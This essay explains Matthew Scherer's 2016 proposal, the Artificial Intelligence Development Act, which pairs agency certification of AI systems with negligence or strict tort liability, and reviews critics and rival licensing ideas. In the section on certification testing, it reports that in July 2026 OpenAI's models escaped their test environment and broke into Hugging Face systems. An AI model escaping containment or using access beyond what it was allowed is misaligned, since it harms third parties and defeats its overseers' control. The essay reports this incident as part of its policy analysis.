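# Matthew Scherer's 2016 proposal to regulate AI through certification and tort liability

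## The 2016 article and the problem it addressed

In the spring of 2016, the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* published *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* by Matthew Scherer, an attorney in Portland, Oregon. Scherer (2016) proposed an American statute, the Artificial Intelligence Development Act (AIDA), under which a new federal agency would certify AI systems as safe. Makers of uncertified systems would face harsher rules if sued. The proposal fills only about six of the article's 48 pages. Most of the rest explains why AI is hard to regulate and which parts of government are suited to regulating it.

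Scherer practised employment law and wrote about AI on the side. He had earlier spent four years as a judicial clerk, a lawyer who assists a judge. He dated his manuscript 30 May 2015 and posted it the next day on SSRN, an online archive of working papers, almost a year before the journal version appeared. Conn (2016) reports in *Is the Legal World Ready for AI?* that public warnings by Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Steve Wozniak led Scherer to the subject. Musk had told a symposium at MIT in 2014 that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and that he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight. People often call for regulation of new technologies, but it struck Scherer that these calls came from the heads of technology companies.

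Scherer found little law that addressed these problems. A few American states had passed statutes on driverless cars and drones, but almost no legislation dealt with AI as such, and virtually no court had worked out who should be liable for harm that an AI system causes. As far as he could tell, no scholar had asked which government institution was best equipped to regulate AI either. That claim is too broad, because Calo (2014), in *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, had already asked whether robotics and AI called for a new federal agency, and had tentatively answered yes. Calo opened with the inquiry into Toyota cars that accelerated without warning, in which the federal road-safety regulator could not untangle the software and had to borrow engineers from NASA. Calo's proposed agency would advise other agencies, lawmakers and courts, and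 would at first make no rules of its own. Scherer added a side-by-side comparison of legislatures, agencies and courts, and proposed an agency whose decisions would have legal consequences.

### The legal terms

A tort is a wrong, other than a broken contract, for which the injured person can sue for compensation. The most common is negligence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law*, the plaintiff (the person suing) must show an injury and show that the defendant breached a duty of reasonable care by acting carelessly. If the defendant took due care and the harm happened anyway, the victim bears the loss. Under strict liability, by contrast, the person responsible for the danger is liable "regardless of his fault," according to the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law's *Strict Liability*.

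Strict liability is most familiar from American cases over defective products. The Congressional Research Service notes that plaintiffs in these cases need not prove carelessness, but they must still prove that the product was defective when the defendant sold it and that the defect caused the injury.

Under joint and several liability, when several parties are liable for the same harm, the victim may collect full damages from any one of them. Suppose a programmer, a manufacturer and a retailer are all liable for a loss of $900,000. The victim may collect the whole sum from the retailer, who must then sue the other two for their shares. If they are bankrupt or untraceable, the retailer, not the victim, bears the cost of their shares.

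Lawyers use *ex ante* for rules that operate before harm occurs, such as safety standards and testing, and *ex post* for remedies that come afterwards, chiefly lawsuits. Scherer borrows the term "public risk" from the legal scholar Peter Huber, who coined it in 1985 for dangers that are centrally or mass-produced, widely spread, and largely beyond the understanding and control of the people exposed to them. Nuclear power and mass-produced consumer goods are standard examples, and Scherer thought AI would almost certainly become another.

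### Why AI is hard to regulate

Regulators need a definition of AI, and Scherer found none that would work. The leading textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, offers eight. Definitions tied to particular feats of intelligence keep changing. Chess, for example, counted as a mark of intelligence until computers became good at it. The AI pioneer John McCarthy complained, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." Definitions based on goals raise the question of whether a machine can intend anything, and if a goal is only an end that someone can state precisely, they cover even a stamping machine. Definitions based on rational action include harmless video-game opponents but exclude erratic programs, which may be more dangerous because they are erratic.

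Scherer settles for a definition he calls "blissfully circular": AI means machines that can do tasks we would say require intelligence if a human did them. The legal scholar John Danaher, who went through the argument step by step for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, doubted that the problem was serious. Governments regulate energy, medicine and transport without exact definitions of any of them. Scherer largely concedes this, and under AIDA the agency would write and revise the definition.

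Foreseeability is a harder problem, because people are generally not liable in tort for harm they could not have foreseen. Scherer's main example is C-Path, a machine-learning program for studying cancer tissue. Pathologists suspected that the stroma, the supportive tissue around a tumour, might help predict the course of the disease. In a large study of breast cancer, the program's analysis showed that features of the stroma were better predictors than features of the cancer cells, contrary to prevailing medical opinion. Scherer attributes this to the way computers search rather than to creativity. A computer can search far more possibilities than a person can, and it does not use the rules of thumb that lead people to discard some of them early.

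Scherer argues that a learning system's behaviour depends partly on data it encounters after it leaves its designers, who can neither control nor predict that data. A court might therefore treat what the system learned from that data as a "superseding cause," an intervening event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability, and the victim might have nobody to sue. This result is awkward because designers often want a system to find surprising solutions, which make it more valuable. They intend the unpredictability in general, though not the particular act that hurts someone. Calo had made much the same point with the phrase "victims without perpetrators," adding that people might use risky systems too much because they will never pay for the damage, or too little because they fear unlimited liability.

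C-Path harmed nobody, and its unexpected result stayed within the task its makers had set. Scherer grants that AI's unexpectedness had so far been limited in this way, so he was predicting a liability gap rather than describing one found in decided cases. Danaher of the IEET thought existing law could close the gap, since strict liability does not depend on fault and vicarious liability already makes some people answer for the acts of others. His reply answers much of the concern, but strict liability removes only the need to prove carelessness. A plaintiff in a product case must still show that the defect was a sufficiently direct cause of the injury, which a defendant can dispute by arguing that there was a superseding cause.

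Scherer also distinguishes between a loss of local control, when the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, and a loss of general control, when nobody can. A malfunction, a security breach, the system's speed or bad programming could cause either. Even a general loss need not be dangerous if the system's objectives match the public's, but matching them is difficult. Russell and Norvig imagine a machine built to minimise human suffering whose best solution is to eliminate humans. Scherer's argument does not depend on such extreme cases. In the "flash crash" of 2010, interacting trading algorithms disrupted the stock market faster than people could intervene. Trades can at least in theory be reversed, but many other harms cannot, and a lawsuit after a catastrophe comes too late to help much.

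In a later interview in *Law and Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Conn, 2017), Scherer attributed these problems to the fact that legal systems everywhere assign rights and duties to people, on the assumption that a person makes any decision affecting someone else's life.

If lawsuits come too late, the natural alternative is to act before harm occurs, and here the way people develop AI gets in the way. Scherer names four features, two of which differ by only the order of two letters:

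- Development can be *discreet*: it needs little visible infrastructure. A nuclear plant is hard to hide, but someone can write code in a dorm room.
- It can be *diffuse*: people working on one component may live far apart, under different governments, with no contract between them.
- It can be *discrete*: different people may design the separate components at different times, without coordinating and without knowing what others will build from them.
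- It can be *opaque*: makers may keep a system's inner workings secret, and outsiders may be unable to reconstruct them.

To show that AI development is diffuse, Scherer cites scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code. By April 2015 its users had made more than 18,000 modifications, and on one day that month nine people in places including Switzerland, France, India and the United States made nineteen. To illustrate opacity, he contrasts AI systems with cars. A car has some 30,000 parts, but manufacturers, suppliers and mechanics all understand how they fit together, whereas a flaw in a complex AI system might be invisible even to the company that installs the system in a product.

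These features weaken lawsuits as well as preventive regulation, because a victim may face dozens of possible defendants, some of whom wrote their code years before anyone thought of the harmful system. They also limit what one country can do alone, since firms that dislike its rules can move the work abroad.

### Why he thought regulation possible

Scherer regarded many of these difficulties as ordinary gaps in the law. Courts have always adjusted their rules of causation as technology changed, and they have long divided liability among the makers of a car's components. Legislatures could reduce opacity by requiring companies to publish code, or by offering tax breaks or lighter liability to those that do. By 2018 opacity troubled him less than the other features, even when it meant that a system's designers might not understand what it had learned. He told a conference at the Federal Reserve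 Bank of Atlanta that doctors used the smallpox vaccine before anyone knew what a virus was, and that regulators today manage drugs whose workings nobody fully understands.

Existing law has no such ready answer to discreet and diffuse development, so Scherer relied on a forecast about industry. Anyone can develop AI on a laptop, he argued, but the important advances would probably come from large companies and governments, which regulators can easily find. Google had paid $500 million for the British company DeepMind in January 2014, one of more than a dozen AI and robotics firms it bought in two years, and IBM, Facebook and Microsoft all had major projects. Scherer also cited an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^18 operations a second. By the figures in his footnotes, that is about thirty times the speed of the fastest supercomputer of 2015 and twenty million times that of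 a typical laptop of 2012. If advanced AI needed close to that much computing power, only governments, large research institutions and big corporations could afford to build it for many years.

Scherer's argument depends heavily on this forecast, which he makes on the condition that the trend continues and computing power proves crucial. IEET's Danaher accepted the reasoning but noted that companies big enough for a regulator to find are also big enough to lobby it. Within two years, Scherer told an Atlanta audience that concentration among technology firms had grown so quickly that his paper had said too little about it. He still considered concentration an easier problem than dispersed development. Governments created regulatory agencies to deal with powerful companies and could enlarge them, but a bigger agency would not obviously help regulate thousands of scattered programmers.

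### Legislatures, agencies and courts

Scherer takes the idea of institutional competence from Henry Hart and Albert Sacks, who held that good government depends on choosing the right institution to make each decision as well as on finding the best policy. He considers only national bodies, because a single state could reach just a fraction of AI research and he thought a comprehensive treaty was a remote prospect.

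Legislatures have the best claim to speak for the public, so Scherer would leave them the questions that depend on values, such as how much public risk is acceptable and whether some police or military decisions should never be handed to a machine. They are weaker on expertise, because members learn about a technology from lobbyists and from committee hearings that most of them do not attend, and they have little time for either. After the 2012 elections, one party's campaign committee advised new members of Congress to spend four to five hours a day on fundraising and similar calls. But a legislature can delegate what it does not understand, and it can still cut the delegate's budget or take the job back.

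An agency can hire specialists who work on one subject full time. It can investigate for itself, which judges seldom do and juries are not allowed to do, and it can set standards before anyone gets hurt. Scherer acknowledges that these advantages shrink when a technology is new. The people who understand the risks are then mostly the ones doing the research, and private firms pay them more than a government can. The field also changes, so experts on current systems may misjudge later ones. Before it sets standards, a federal agency must prepare a regulatory analysis, obtain White House approval and invite public comment, and by then the product may have done its harm or become obsolete. Finally, an agency's independence from elections leaves it open to the charge that it is undemocratic.

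Courts are very good at finding out what happened in one case. Their rules let each side demand the other's documents and question its witnesses, which can reveal design decisions that outsiders would not otherwise see. The same rules exclude most evidence about what usually happens. For example, a jury hears about the client whose money an investment program lost, but little or nothing about the clients it made richer. Courts must also wait for someone to sue, and their rulings accumulate slowly and differ between states. Scherer, following Huber, argues that judges and juries tend to overrate unfamiliar dangers and underrate old ones.

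Scherer's strongest criticism of the courts concerns incentives. Plaintiffs' lawyers choose cases that will pay, which may not be those with the greatest public risk, and each side hires experts who will support it. He later called this mismatch his biggest pet peeve about the American legal system, and it is the main reason for his choice between agencies and courts. An agency's experts may be out of date, but they can recognise a crank among their colleagues, whereas a jury may hear only one or two paid experts from each side and have no good way to tell who is right.

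Scherer proposes that the legislature set the goals of AI regulation and create an agency to write the detailed rules and judge whether particular systems are safe. Courts would decide who pays once a system has caused harm.

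## How certification and liability would work together

Under AIDA, a company could sell an AI system without certification, but it would then be strictly liable for any harm the system caused. If the Agency certified the system, the company would be liable only for negligence. In the article's abstract, Scherer calls this an "indirect" form of regulation based on "differential tort liability." The government would influence companies by changing the lawsuits they can expect. Scherer offered the scheme to start a conversation and left most of the detail to the Agency.

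### The statute and the Agency

The statute would begin with a purpose clause: AI should be safe, secure, controllable by people and aligned with human interests. The clause sets no level of acceptable risk. Scherer wanted legislators to set that level, but under his scheme the Agency would largely do so when writing the certification standards.

Congress would keep more control over the definition of AI and would have to ratify each version the Agency wrote, because the definition determines which systems the Agency can regulate. Ratification would stop the Agency from expanding its own powers, but a revision might have to wait for a busy Congress while the technology advances.

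The Agency would have a policymaking side and a certification side, both run by people with training or experience in AI. A Board of Governors, appointed by the executive with the legislature's approval, would make the rules. It would hold public hearings and publish each proposed rule several months before voting on it, so outsiders could comment. The certification staff would judge individual systems. The Agency would have to adjust its mix of specialists as AI research changed direction.

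Scherer wanted the Agency to be independent, like the Federal Reserve and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, so that electoral politics would not affect decisions about particular systems. Congress usually protected such independence by letting the President dismiss board members only for a stated cause, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) ended that protection for Federal Trade Commission members. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Congress probably can no longer give it to members of any commission that exercises executive power, which includes writing binding rules for private parties. AIDA's Board would write such rules. On the same day, the Court upheld the protection for the Federal Reserve's governors, but it relied on the Federal Reserve's "distinct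 historical tradition," which a new AI agency would lack.

The ruling does not change the certificates or the liability rules, but a President who disliked the Board's standards could now replace its members. Congress could respond by requiring a supermajority for the Board's decisions, though the Congressional Research Service warns that such requirements may keep an agency from acting quickly, or at all.

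### How a system would earn a certificate

A company seeking certification would first have to run its own tests in a closed environment and include the results in its application to the Agency. Scherer suggests that the testing rules might exclude networked computers, robots, systems with access to a 3-D printer, and systems above some threshold of computing power. These suggestions are now outdated, because developers run large AI models on many linked computers. A strict rule of this kind would keep the most powerful systems out of approved testing, and therefore out of certification. The Agency could correct such a mistake fairly quickly, because changes to the testing rules would take effect at once, with public comment and a ratifying vote afterwards.

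Tests that followed the Agency's rules would be exempt from strict liability. Otherwise, to gather the evidence for a certificate, a developer would have to take the legal risk that the certificate is meant to reduce. But the exemption is only as safe as the closed environment in which the tests run. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the legal research institute LawAI, describes a failure of this kind. In July 2026, during an internal security test, OpenAI's models got out of their test environment and broke into part of the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Under AIDA, a company harmed in this way would presumably have to prove negligence if the test had followed the Agency's rules.

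A company applying for certification would submit the system's complete source code, a description of the hardware and software it used for testing, the test results, and anything else relevant to safety. The Agency would then run its own tests and judge the system against published standards, which might cover the risk of physical injury, how well the system's goals match human ones, and how people could keep control of it.

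Companies would dislike handing over their code. Greg Scopino, a lawyer at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures markets, replied to Scherer at the Atlanta conference in 2018 that the Commission had proposed a repository for the source code of trading algorithms, and the industry had reacted with near anger. Firms worried about trade secrets and about hackers, who had broken into federal computers before. They also feared that the government economist who studied their algorithm might be working for a competitor a month later. Scopino doubted that the Commission could make sense of all the code anyway, and thought such a requirement politically unfeasible. This objection applies less to AIDA than to a compulsory scheme, because a company could keep its code secret and accept strict liability. But if many companies did this, the Agency would learn little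 about their systems.

Danaher raised a more basic doubt in his commentary for IEET. If AI systems act in ways their own designers cannot anticipate, the Agency's staff can hardly anticipate them either, so it is unclear how reliable a finding of safety would be. AIDA would partly address this by letting the Agency certify a system only for certain settings, or only in combination with certain safety procedures, which narrows what its staff would have to predict. A system that keeps learning after the tests would remain a problem, because the staff would have examined it only before that learning.

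A company whose system is certified for one use, such as driving cars, could apply through a faster process to use it in another setting, such as aircraft. New versions of a certified system would also get a shorter review, perhaps modelled on the one American regulators use for generic copies of approved drugs.

Systems already in commercial operation twelve months before enactment would be presumptively exempt from the whole scheme, to avoid upsetting companies' and customers' expectations. The Agency could set up a separate process to review any that seemed dangerous. Scherer does not say whether an exempt program keeps its exemption after an update. Because companies update software constantly, the exemption would fade within a few years if updates ended it, but would last indefinitely if they did not.

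### The two liability tracks

To win a case over a certified system, the victim would have to prove negligence in its design, manufacture or operation. Scherer describes the certificate as a partial "regulatory compliance defense" because it removes only strict liability. A complete defence would defeat the lawsuit once the company showed that it had obeyed the regulator. Although Scherer calls the result "limited" liability, a victim who proves negligence can still recover the whole loss.

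A company that develops, sells or operates an uncertified system would be strictly liable for any harm the system causes. The proposal's wording requires only that the system caused the harm, so victims, unlike plaintiffs in product cases, would apparently not have to show a defect. But Scherer does not say whether a defendant could avoid liability by arguing that the system's later experience was a superseding cause.

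Liability for uncertified systems would also be joint and several. The law professor David Vladeck had proposed something similar for driverless cars, treating the companies behind a car as a "common enterprise." Scherer avoided that phrase because courts usually look for shared managers, offices or money before they find a common enterprise, and the people who write different parts of an AI system may have no connection. Danaher, writing for IEET, took the rule to be a way of reaching scattered developers, but objected that it assumes they are all working towards something like a consumer product. The objection has some merit, because AIDA's strict liability covers systems offered for commercial sale or use, and a group that gives its code away may not be offering it for either.

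A victim who wins a negligence case over a certified system might find that the losing company cannot pay. If every private company involved in developing or operating the system is insolvent, the victim could claim the shortfall from a fund run by the Agency and financed by its fees or by Congress. Read literally, the requirement that every company be insolvent would block a claim if the careless designer were bankrupt but the operator, who did nothing wrong and owes the victim nothing, were solvent.

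Whenever someone won a negligence suit over the design of a certified system, the Agency would have to publish a report, like those the National Transportation Safety Board publishes on aviation accidents. The reports would show engineers, and the Agency itself, what the certification staff had missed. But the Agency would not have to report on cases that settled or on accidents in which nobody was careless, even though those accidents could involve the unforeseen behaviour that engineers would most need to understand.

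### What a certificate is worth

To see how the two tracks would influence a company, suppose it makes software that drives forklifts in warehouses. Each year there is a 1% chance that the software will cause an accident costing $10 million, and a victim could prove negligence in 30% of such accidents.

Without a certificate, the company pays for every accident, so its expected liability is 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 a year. With a certificate, it pays in only 30% of those cases, so its expected liability falls to $30,000. The certificate therefore saves the company money if its full cost is less than $70,000 a year, including testing, fees, sales lost during the review, and any damage from disclosing the code.

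In general, let *p* be the yearly chance of an accident, *L* the loss it causes, *q* the chance that a victim can prove negligence, and *C* the yearly cost of certification. A company that looks only at expected cost will apply if:

*C* < (1 − *q*) × *p* × *L*

The formula leaves out legal fees and assumes that the company bears the whole loss and can afford to pay it, but it still shows which companies would apply. If the possible loss were $1 million instead of $10 million, the certificate would save only $7,000 a year, and few companies would submit their source code for that. AIDA would attract makers of dangerous systems more than makers of harmless ones, as a safety regulator would want. The saving also shrinks as negligence becomes easier to prove. At *q* = 90%, the forklift company would save only $10,000 a year.

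### When someone changes a certified system

A certificate covers the system that the Agency examined, but other companies may alter that system before it reaches the user. Scherer expected frequent disputes over whether this had happened. A court would hold a pretrial hearing to determine whether the system still matched a certified version when it caused the harm and, if not, at what point it stopped matching. Companies responsible for the system before that point would keep the certificate's protection, while those responsible after it would face strict liability.

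Suppose the forklift company has its certificate and sells the software through a distributor. The distributor raises the software's speed limit and sells the altered version to a warehouse, where a forklift hits a visitor and causes a loss of $10 million. The manufacturer's liability depends partly on its contract with the distributor. Under one rule Scherer suggests, a manufacturer would lose its protection if it sold to a distributor or retailer without a licence forbidding changes.

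| What happened | Manufacturer | Distributor | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changed the software | Liable if negligent | Liable if negligent | Liable if negligent |
| The distributor changed it, in breach of the licence | Liable if negligent | Strictly liable | Strictly liable |
| The distributor changed it, and no licence forbade this | Strictly liable | Strictly liable | Strictly liable |

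If the distributor broke the licence, the visitor could collect all $10 million from either the distributor or the warehouse without proving that anyone was careless. The warehouse might have to pay even if it did not know that the software had been modified. Scherer intends this liability to give sellers and operators a reason to examine what they buy, and to discourage people from making changes they are not confident are safe. A large retailer might manage such an examination, but a small warehouse would probably have to rely on the distributor's word.

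The hearing works well when a person changed the software on a known date. But a learning system may stop matching the certified version without anyone altering it. If its learning ends the certificate's protection, the court has no modifying company to hold responsible, and strict liability might fall on the operator using the system while it learned. If the protection continues, the victim must prove negligence over behaviour that nobody designed. Discussing autonomous weapons in the 2017 interview with Conn, Scherer said it seemed "almost unfair" to blame the original manufacturer for what a system learned once it was beyond the manufacturer's control. The remark suggests that he would not want the manufacturer to be strictly liable, but it leaves open who should pay instead. The Agency might solve part of the problem by certifying a system to learn only within fixed limits, or by requiring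 periodic reviews.

### Victims who recover nothing

Suppose now that nobody has altered the certified software, and a forklift injures the visitor in a way that no reasonable engineer could have foreseen. The visitor cannot prove negligence and so recovers nothing. The fund does not help, because it pays only people who have already won their case.

This result is hard to reconcile with Scherer's worry about the victims of unforeseeable behaviour, since he presents AIDA as a way to ensure their compensation. It would largely do so when the AI system is uncertified, but these victims would lose out when it is certified. They might even do worse than under existing law, because certification would take away their claim for a defect where courts treat an AI system as a product.

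In the invented example, the $70,000 a year that the company saves would otherwise have gone to victims. Certification can make up for this only by preventing accidents, which matters most when the harm is a death or a serious injury that money cannot put right. Suppose the Agency's review cuts the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5%. Expected harm then falls from $100,000 to $50,000, but victims recover only $15,000 of that $50,000 and bear the other $35,000. Under strict liability alone, expected harm would stay at $100,000, but a solvent company would pay for all of it.

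A fund that paid without proof of negligence would narrow the gap. Scopino's reply to Scherer describes a proposal of this sort by Yesha Yadav of Vanderbilt Law School. She argued that complex financial systems always produce some errors, so people can act reasonably and still cause enormous losses. She proposed making exchanges liable and adding a joint fund for market disruptions. AIDA already provides for a fund, and Congress could open it to anyone injured by a certified system. That would cost far more than covering bankrupt defendants, and if fees on applicants paid for it, fewer companies would find certification worthwhile.

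### The middle course and the alternatives

Scherer argues that AIDA is less coercive than a ban on uncertified systems but still gives developers a strong reason to build in safety features. He also argues that liability makes the price of an AI system reflect its risks. This is more accurate for uncertified systems than for certified ones. With a certificate, the forklift company would have to recover only $30,000 a year of expected liability from its customers, instead of $100,000, though its software may be just as dangerous.

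Scherer lists several alternatives that he considers at least as plausible as his own scheme. The mildest comes from the legal scholar John McGinnis, who proposed a government body to subsidise research on AI safety. Scherer doubts that subsidies alone would achieve much, because private spending on AI would far exceed them and developers would still need a reason to use the findings. He might therefore add strong tort rules to penalise developers who ignored the research.

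Legislators could instead require manufacturers and operators to buy insurance from approved insurers, whose premiums would put a price on the risk. In Atlanta in 2018, Scherer called this one of the more promising market solutions, but he pointed out that insurers have trouble estimating the risks of a new technology and covering very large disasters.

A related idea is to treat an AI system as a legal person, as the law already treats a corporation. The system could own assets, and victims would sue it instead of its owners. The owners would be liable for unintended harm only if the system held too little money or a court found some other reason to disregard its separate legal status. Scherer suggests that the law might build up the system's assets by setting a minimum wage for AI systems that do work requiring human judgement, high enough to cover the harm they are expected to cause. The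 forklift software would need $100,000 a year. At that rate it would take a century to save the cost of one accident, so the idea would work only if many systems pooled their money or bought insurance.

Legislators might also rely on the public to find the dangers in AI systems, much as Wikipedia relies on its readers to correct errors, by requiring companies to publish the systems' code and specifications. Scherer returned to this idea in 2018, citing the European Union's rules on chemicals as his inspiration. He expected companies to release enough information for users, competitors and others to judge a system's risks and report them, but not to explain every decision it made. He admitted that publication would expose trade secrets and create security problems, but thought most companies would prefer it to a sudden overreaction by Congress.

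The strictest alternative is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) system for new medicines, which companies may not sell until they have passed several phases of testing and the agency has approved them. Scherer told the Atlanta audience that AIDA resembles this system in some ways, but he answered "Absolutely not" to his own question of whether AI needed an agency like the FDA. In the article, however, he allows that such a rigorous approach might be necessary if AI poses a catastrophic risk, and he expects people who share Musk's fears to favour stricter oversight.

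## Early reception, and whether AI should need approval before sale

The first responses to Scherer's article appeared before the journal printed it. In 2015 John Danaher wrote two commentaries on the manuscript, and only the second deals with AIDA. The first, IEET's *Is Effective Regulation of AI Possible?*, divides the difficulties Scherer describes into eight problems. Danaher thought diffuse development and opacity were the most serious. Diffuse development calls for cooperation between governments, and he was not optimistic about that, given their record on climate change and nuclear proliferation. He expected opacity to get worse as regulators themselves came to rely on AI.

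In the second commentary, from November 2015, Danaher called AIDA clever in a way, and probably better than nothing. But he found it ironic that Scherer had explained so well why AI is hard to regulate and then proposed a scheme that seemed to ignore two of the reasons. Those reasons are that regulators may be unable to find the developers or to foresee what a system will do.

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the dangers of AI, recommended the article in January 2016. In the recommendation, Conn explained Scherer's diagnosis but left out AIDA. The Institute published its podcast with Scherer on 31 March 2017 and reposted it in January 2026 as *Law and Ethics of AI with Ryan Jenkins and Matt Scherer*. The interview is the same one, since Scherer refers in it to the 2016 presidential election as last year's.

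The lawyer Greg Scopino discussed AIDA in detail in his 2018 reply in Atlanta. He agreed with much of it, having himself argued for using tort law against harmful trading algorithms. But he doubted that liability could do everything a financial regulator does, such as deciding how much capital a bank must hold or whether a broker is fit to deal with customers.

Later writers who wanted a new regulator usually took drug regulation as their starting point. AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency?* traces proposals for an "FDA for AI" back to 2017 and does not list Scherer among their sources. That is reasonable, since AIDA would not ban anything. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Arbel, Tokson and Lin wrote that legal scholarship had offered little on regulating AI as a technology rather than its particular uses, eight years after Scherer had complained of "radio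 silence" on the subject.

Scherer was never strongly committed to AIDA. In the 2017 podcast he told Conn that he was planning a follow-up paper and had become more open to self-regulation. He argued that the internet was decentralising the economy, so methods of managing risk from before the Industrial Revolution might make sense again. He also thought the large AI companies were unusually willing to be open, more so than many governments. A year later he was less hopeful about industry standards. He told his Atlanta audience that such standards are usually weak or unenforced, because any firm can leave the body that sets them. He added that he was not confident AIDA was the right approach either.

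### The case for approval

Andrew Tutt (2017), in *An FDA for Algorithms*, argued that companies should need a federal agency's permission before they sell or distribute certain complex and dangerous algorithms. Like Scherer, he worried about systems that fail in ways their makers cannot predict or explain. For example, IBM's Watson answered "Toronto" to a question about American cities while beating two human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* Its engineers could suggest several explanations but did not know which was right.

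Tutt concluded that lawsuits could not control such systems. Courts have a workable idea of what carelessness means for a person but not for an algorithm. If a hiring program discriminates, the cause may be a programmer's mistake, prejudice recorded in the training data or chance, and nobody may be able to tell which. Companies also copy and alter code for purposes its author never imagined. Tutt did not direct this argument at AIDA, but it applies fairly strongly there because AIDA's only incentive for companies is the prospect of lawsuits. Strict liability spares the victim from proving carelessness, but the company pays nothing if the victim cannot show that the system caused the harm.

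Tutt's agency would leave most algorithms alone. It would sort algorithms by how predictable and explainable they are and set measurable standards for the dangerous ones. A self-driving car, for example, might have to show with 95% confidence that it would be involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a figure based on American roads in 2012. The agency could also approve a system for one use only, such as cruise control on highways, and punish companies that sold it for others.

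Tutt's main evidence that the public would accept such regulation is the history of the FDA. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and sold it without testing its toxicity. More than a hundred people died, many of them children, and in 1938 Congress gave the FDA power to review new drugs before sale. After the sedative thalidomide caused birth defects around the world, Congress tightened the rules on testing. Tutt expected AI to follow the same pattern of crisis and response unless legislators acted first. The history supports this prediction better than it supports his remedy, because laws passed in response to a disaster can be bad ones.

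AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) examines the drug system more closely and attributes the FDA's power to its control over entry to the market. A drug company earns nothing from a new drug until the FDA approves it, so it has a strong reason to cooperate. Once the drug is on sale, the FDA's influence drops sharply. Technology companies don't need such approval to sell their products, and the largest can treat fines as an ordinary business expense.

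A large company could treat strict liability the same way. A certificate would save the forklift company in the earlier example $70,000 a year in expected liability, but the company could instead pay that sum, keep its code secret and go on selling. Scherer would answer that this is how the scheme should work, because the company then bears the cost of its own risk. But it bears that cost only if victims sue successfully and it can pay them, the two assumptions Tutt and AI Now have most reason to doubt.

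AI Now also values approval because it makes companies produce evidence. Before companies had to prove their drugs safe and effective, they had little reason to find out how the drugs worked. The same requirement might make AI companies study their products, whereas AIDA would collect evidence only from companies that applied for a certificate. The FDA examines both whether a drug is safe and whether it works, because it can't weigh the risks without knowing the benefits, but Scherer's suggested standards deal only with safety.

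Still, AI Now takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency, and considers "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor. It also warns about funding an agency through applicants' fees, which might partly fund AIDA. By a 2022 estimate, company fees pay for about 65% of the FDA's work, and the FDA must account to those companies for how it spends the money.

### The case against licensing

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency to license the most capable AI systems. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson replied in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*. R Street favours free markets, but their argument does not depend on opposing all regulation.

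Congress creates agencies to gather expertise it lacks, but Thierer and Chilson argue that regulating AI takes many kinds of expertise. Although AI engineers share a core of technical knowledge, someone who can judge the dangers of AI in policing may know nothing about its dangers in transport. Dozens of agencies already employ people who understand these subjects. A single regulator for all AI would have to reproduce the whole government's range of expertise on a smaller scale.

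Scopino had given an example in Atlanta. A company run by Anthony Vartuli sold a program called Recurrence that told customers when to buy and sell futures. Its advertising claimed that the program had turned $2,500 into $130,000, but it tended to lose money. The case reached a federal appeals court in 2000. The law treated the seller as a commodity trading adviser, a category that regulators already supervised, so nobody needed to decide whether Recurrence was intelligent. Scopino expected most questions about AI in finance to take this form, and thought financial regulators were already becoming AI regulators.

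Tutt had anticipated this objection. The same learning algorithm might one day drive a car and fly an aircraft, and two agencies examining it separately would each have to learn what the other knew. His point has become stronger since companies began selling one general model for thousands of purposes. But it supports a shared body of technical experts more clearly than a single agency that makes the final decision on every use. The road-safety and aviation regulators could consult the same experts and still set their own standards.

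Thierer and Chilson's second argument is that established companies would help write the first rules and could use them to raise their rivals' costs. Altman's call for licensing made this suspicion easy to believe. The risk is smaller under AIDA because a small company could always sell without a certificate, but it would then face strict liability, while a larger competitor that could afford certification would not.

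They also object that AI companies update their products weekly or even daily, so an official audit might be obsolete before it was finished. They want the government to look at each use of AI separately, ask whether markets, professional norms or an existing agency already deal with the danger, and fill the remaining gaps. This approach would work poorly against a hazard that no particular agency is responsible for. R Street would not accept AIDA as a compromise either, since Thierer and Chilson list expanded liability for developers among the proposals they consider harmful.

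Scherer's best reply to both camps is that a mistaken rejection would do less harm under AIDA. If an approval agency wrongly rejects a medical system, nobody can use it, but a company wrongly rejected by AIDA's Agency could still sell its system if it were confident enough to answer for any injuries. That matters because, as Scherer stressed in Atlanta, producers know more about the risks of a new technology than regulators do. Strict liability makes a company risk its own money on that knowledge. Unlike R Street's approach, AIDA would also give the company a reason to let outsiders examine the system before anyone gets hurt.

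### Can a regulator reach the developers?

Each of these schemes needs a person or company to regulate, which raises Danaher's first objection again. Scherer's answer depended on his forecast that large, visible companies would make the important advances. He was right about the most advanced systems. Large American companies such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic develop the leading models, and smaller firms depend on computing infrastructure that, as AI Now notes, Google, Amazon and Microsoft dominate. An American agency could easily find these companies.

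The forecast did not anticipate that a large company might give its model away. The developer of an "open-weight" model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone can then download, run and alter it. The Chinese company Moonshot, for example, publishes the weights of its Kimi models. Moonshot is a large company rather than a lone programmer, so the regulator knows who made the models, but the company is abroad and copies are widespread.

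Approval before sale works badly for AI models that Americans can download from abroad. The FDA can have border officials detain a suspect shipment of drugs, as AI Now describes, but no official checks a model before an American user downloads it. Tutt's rule covers distribution as well as sale, so it could stop an American company from publishing a dangerous model, but it could not easily stop a foreign company such as Moonshot.

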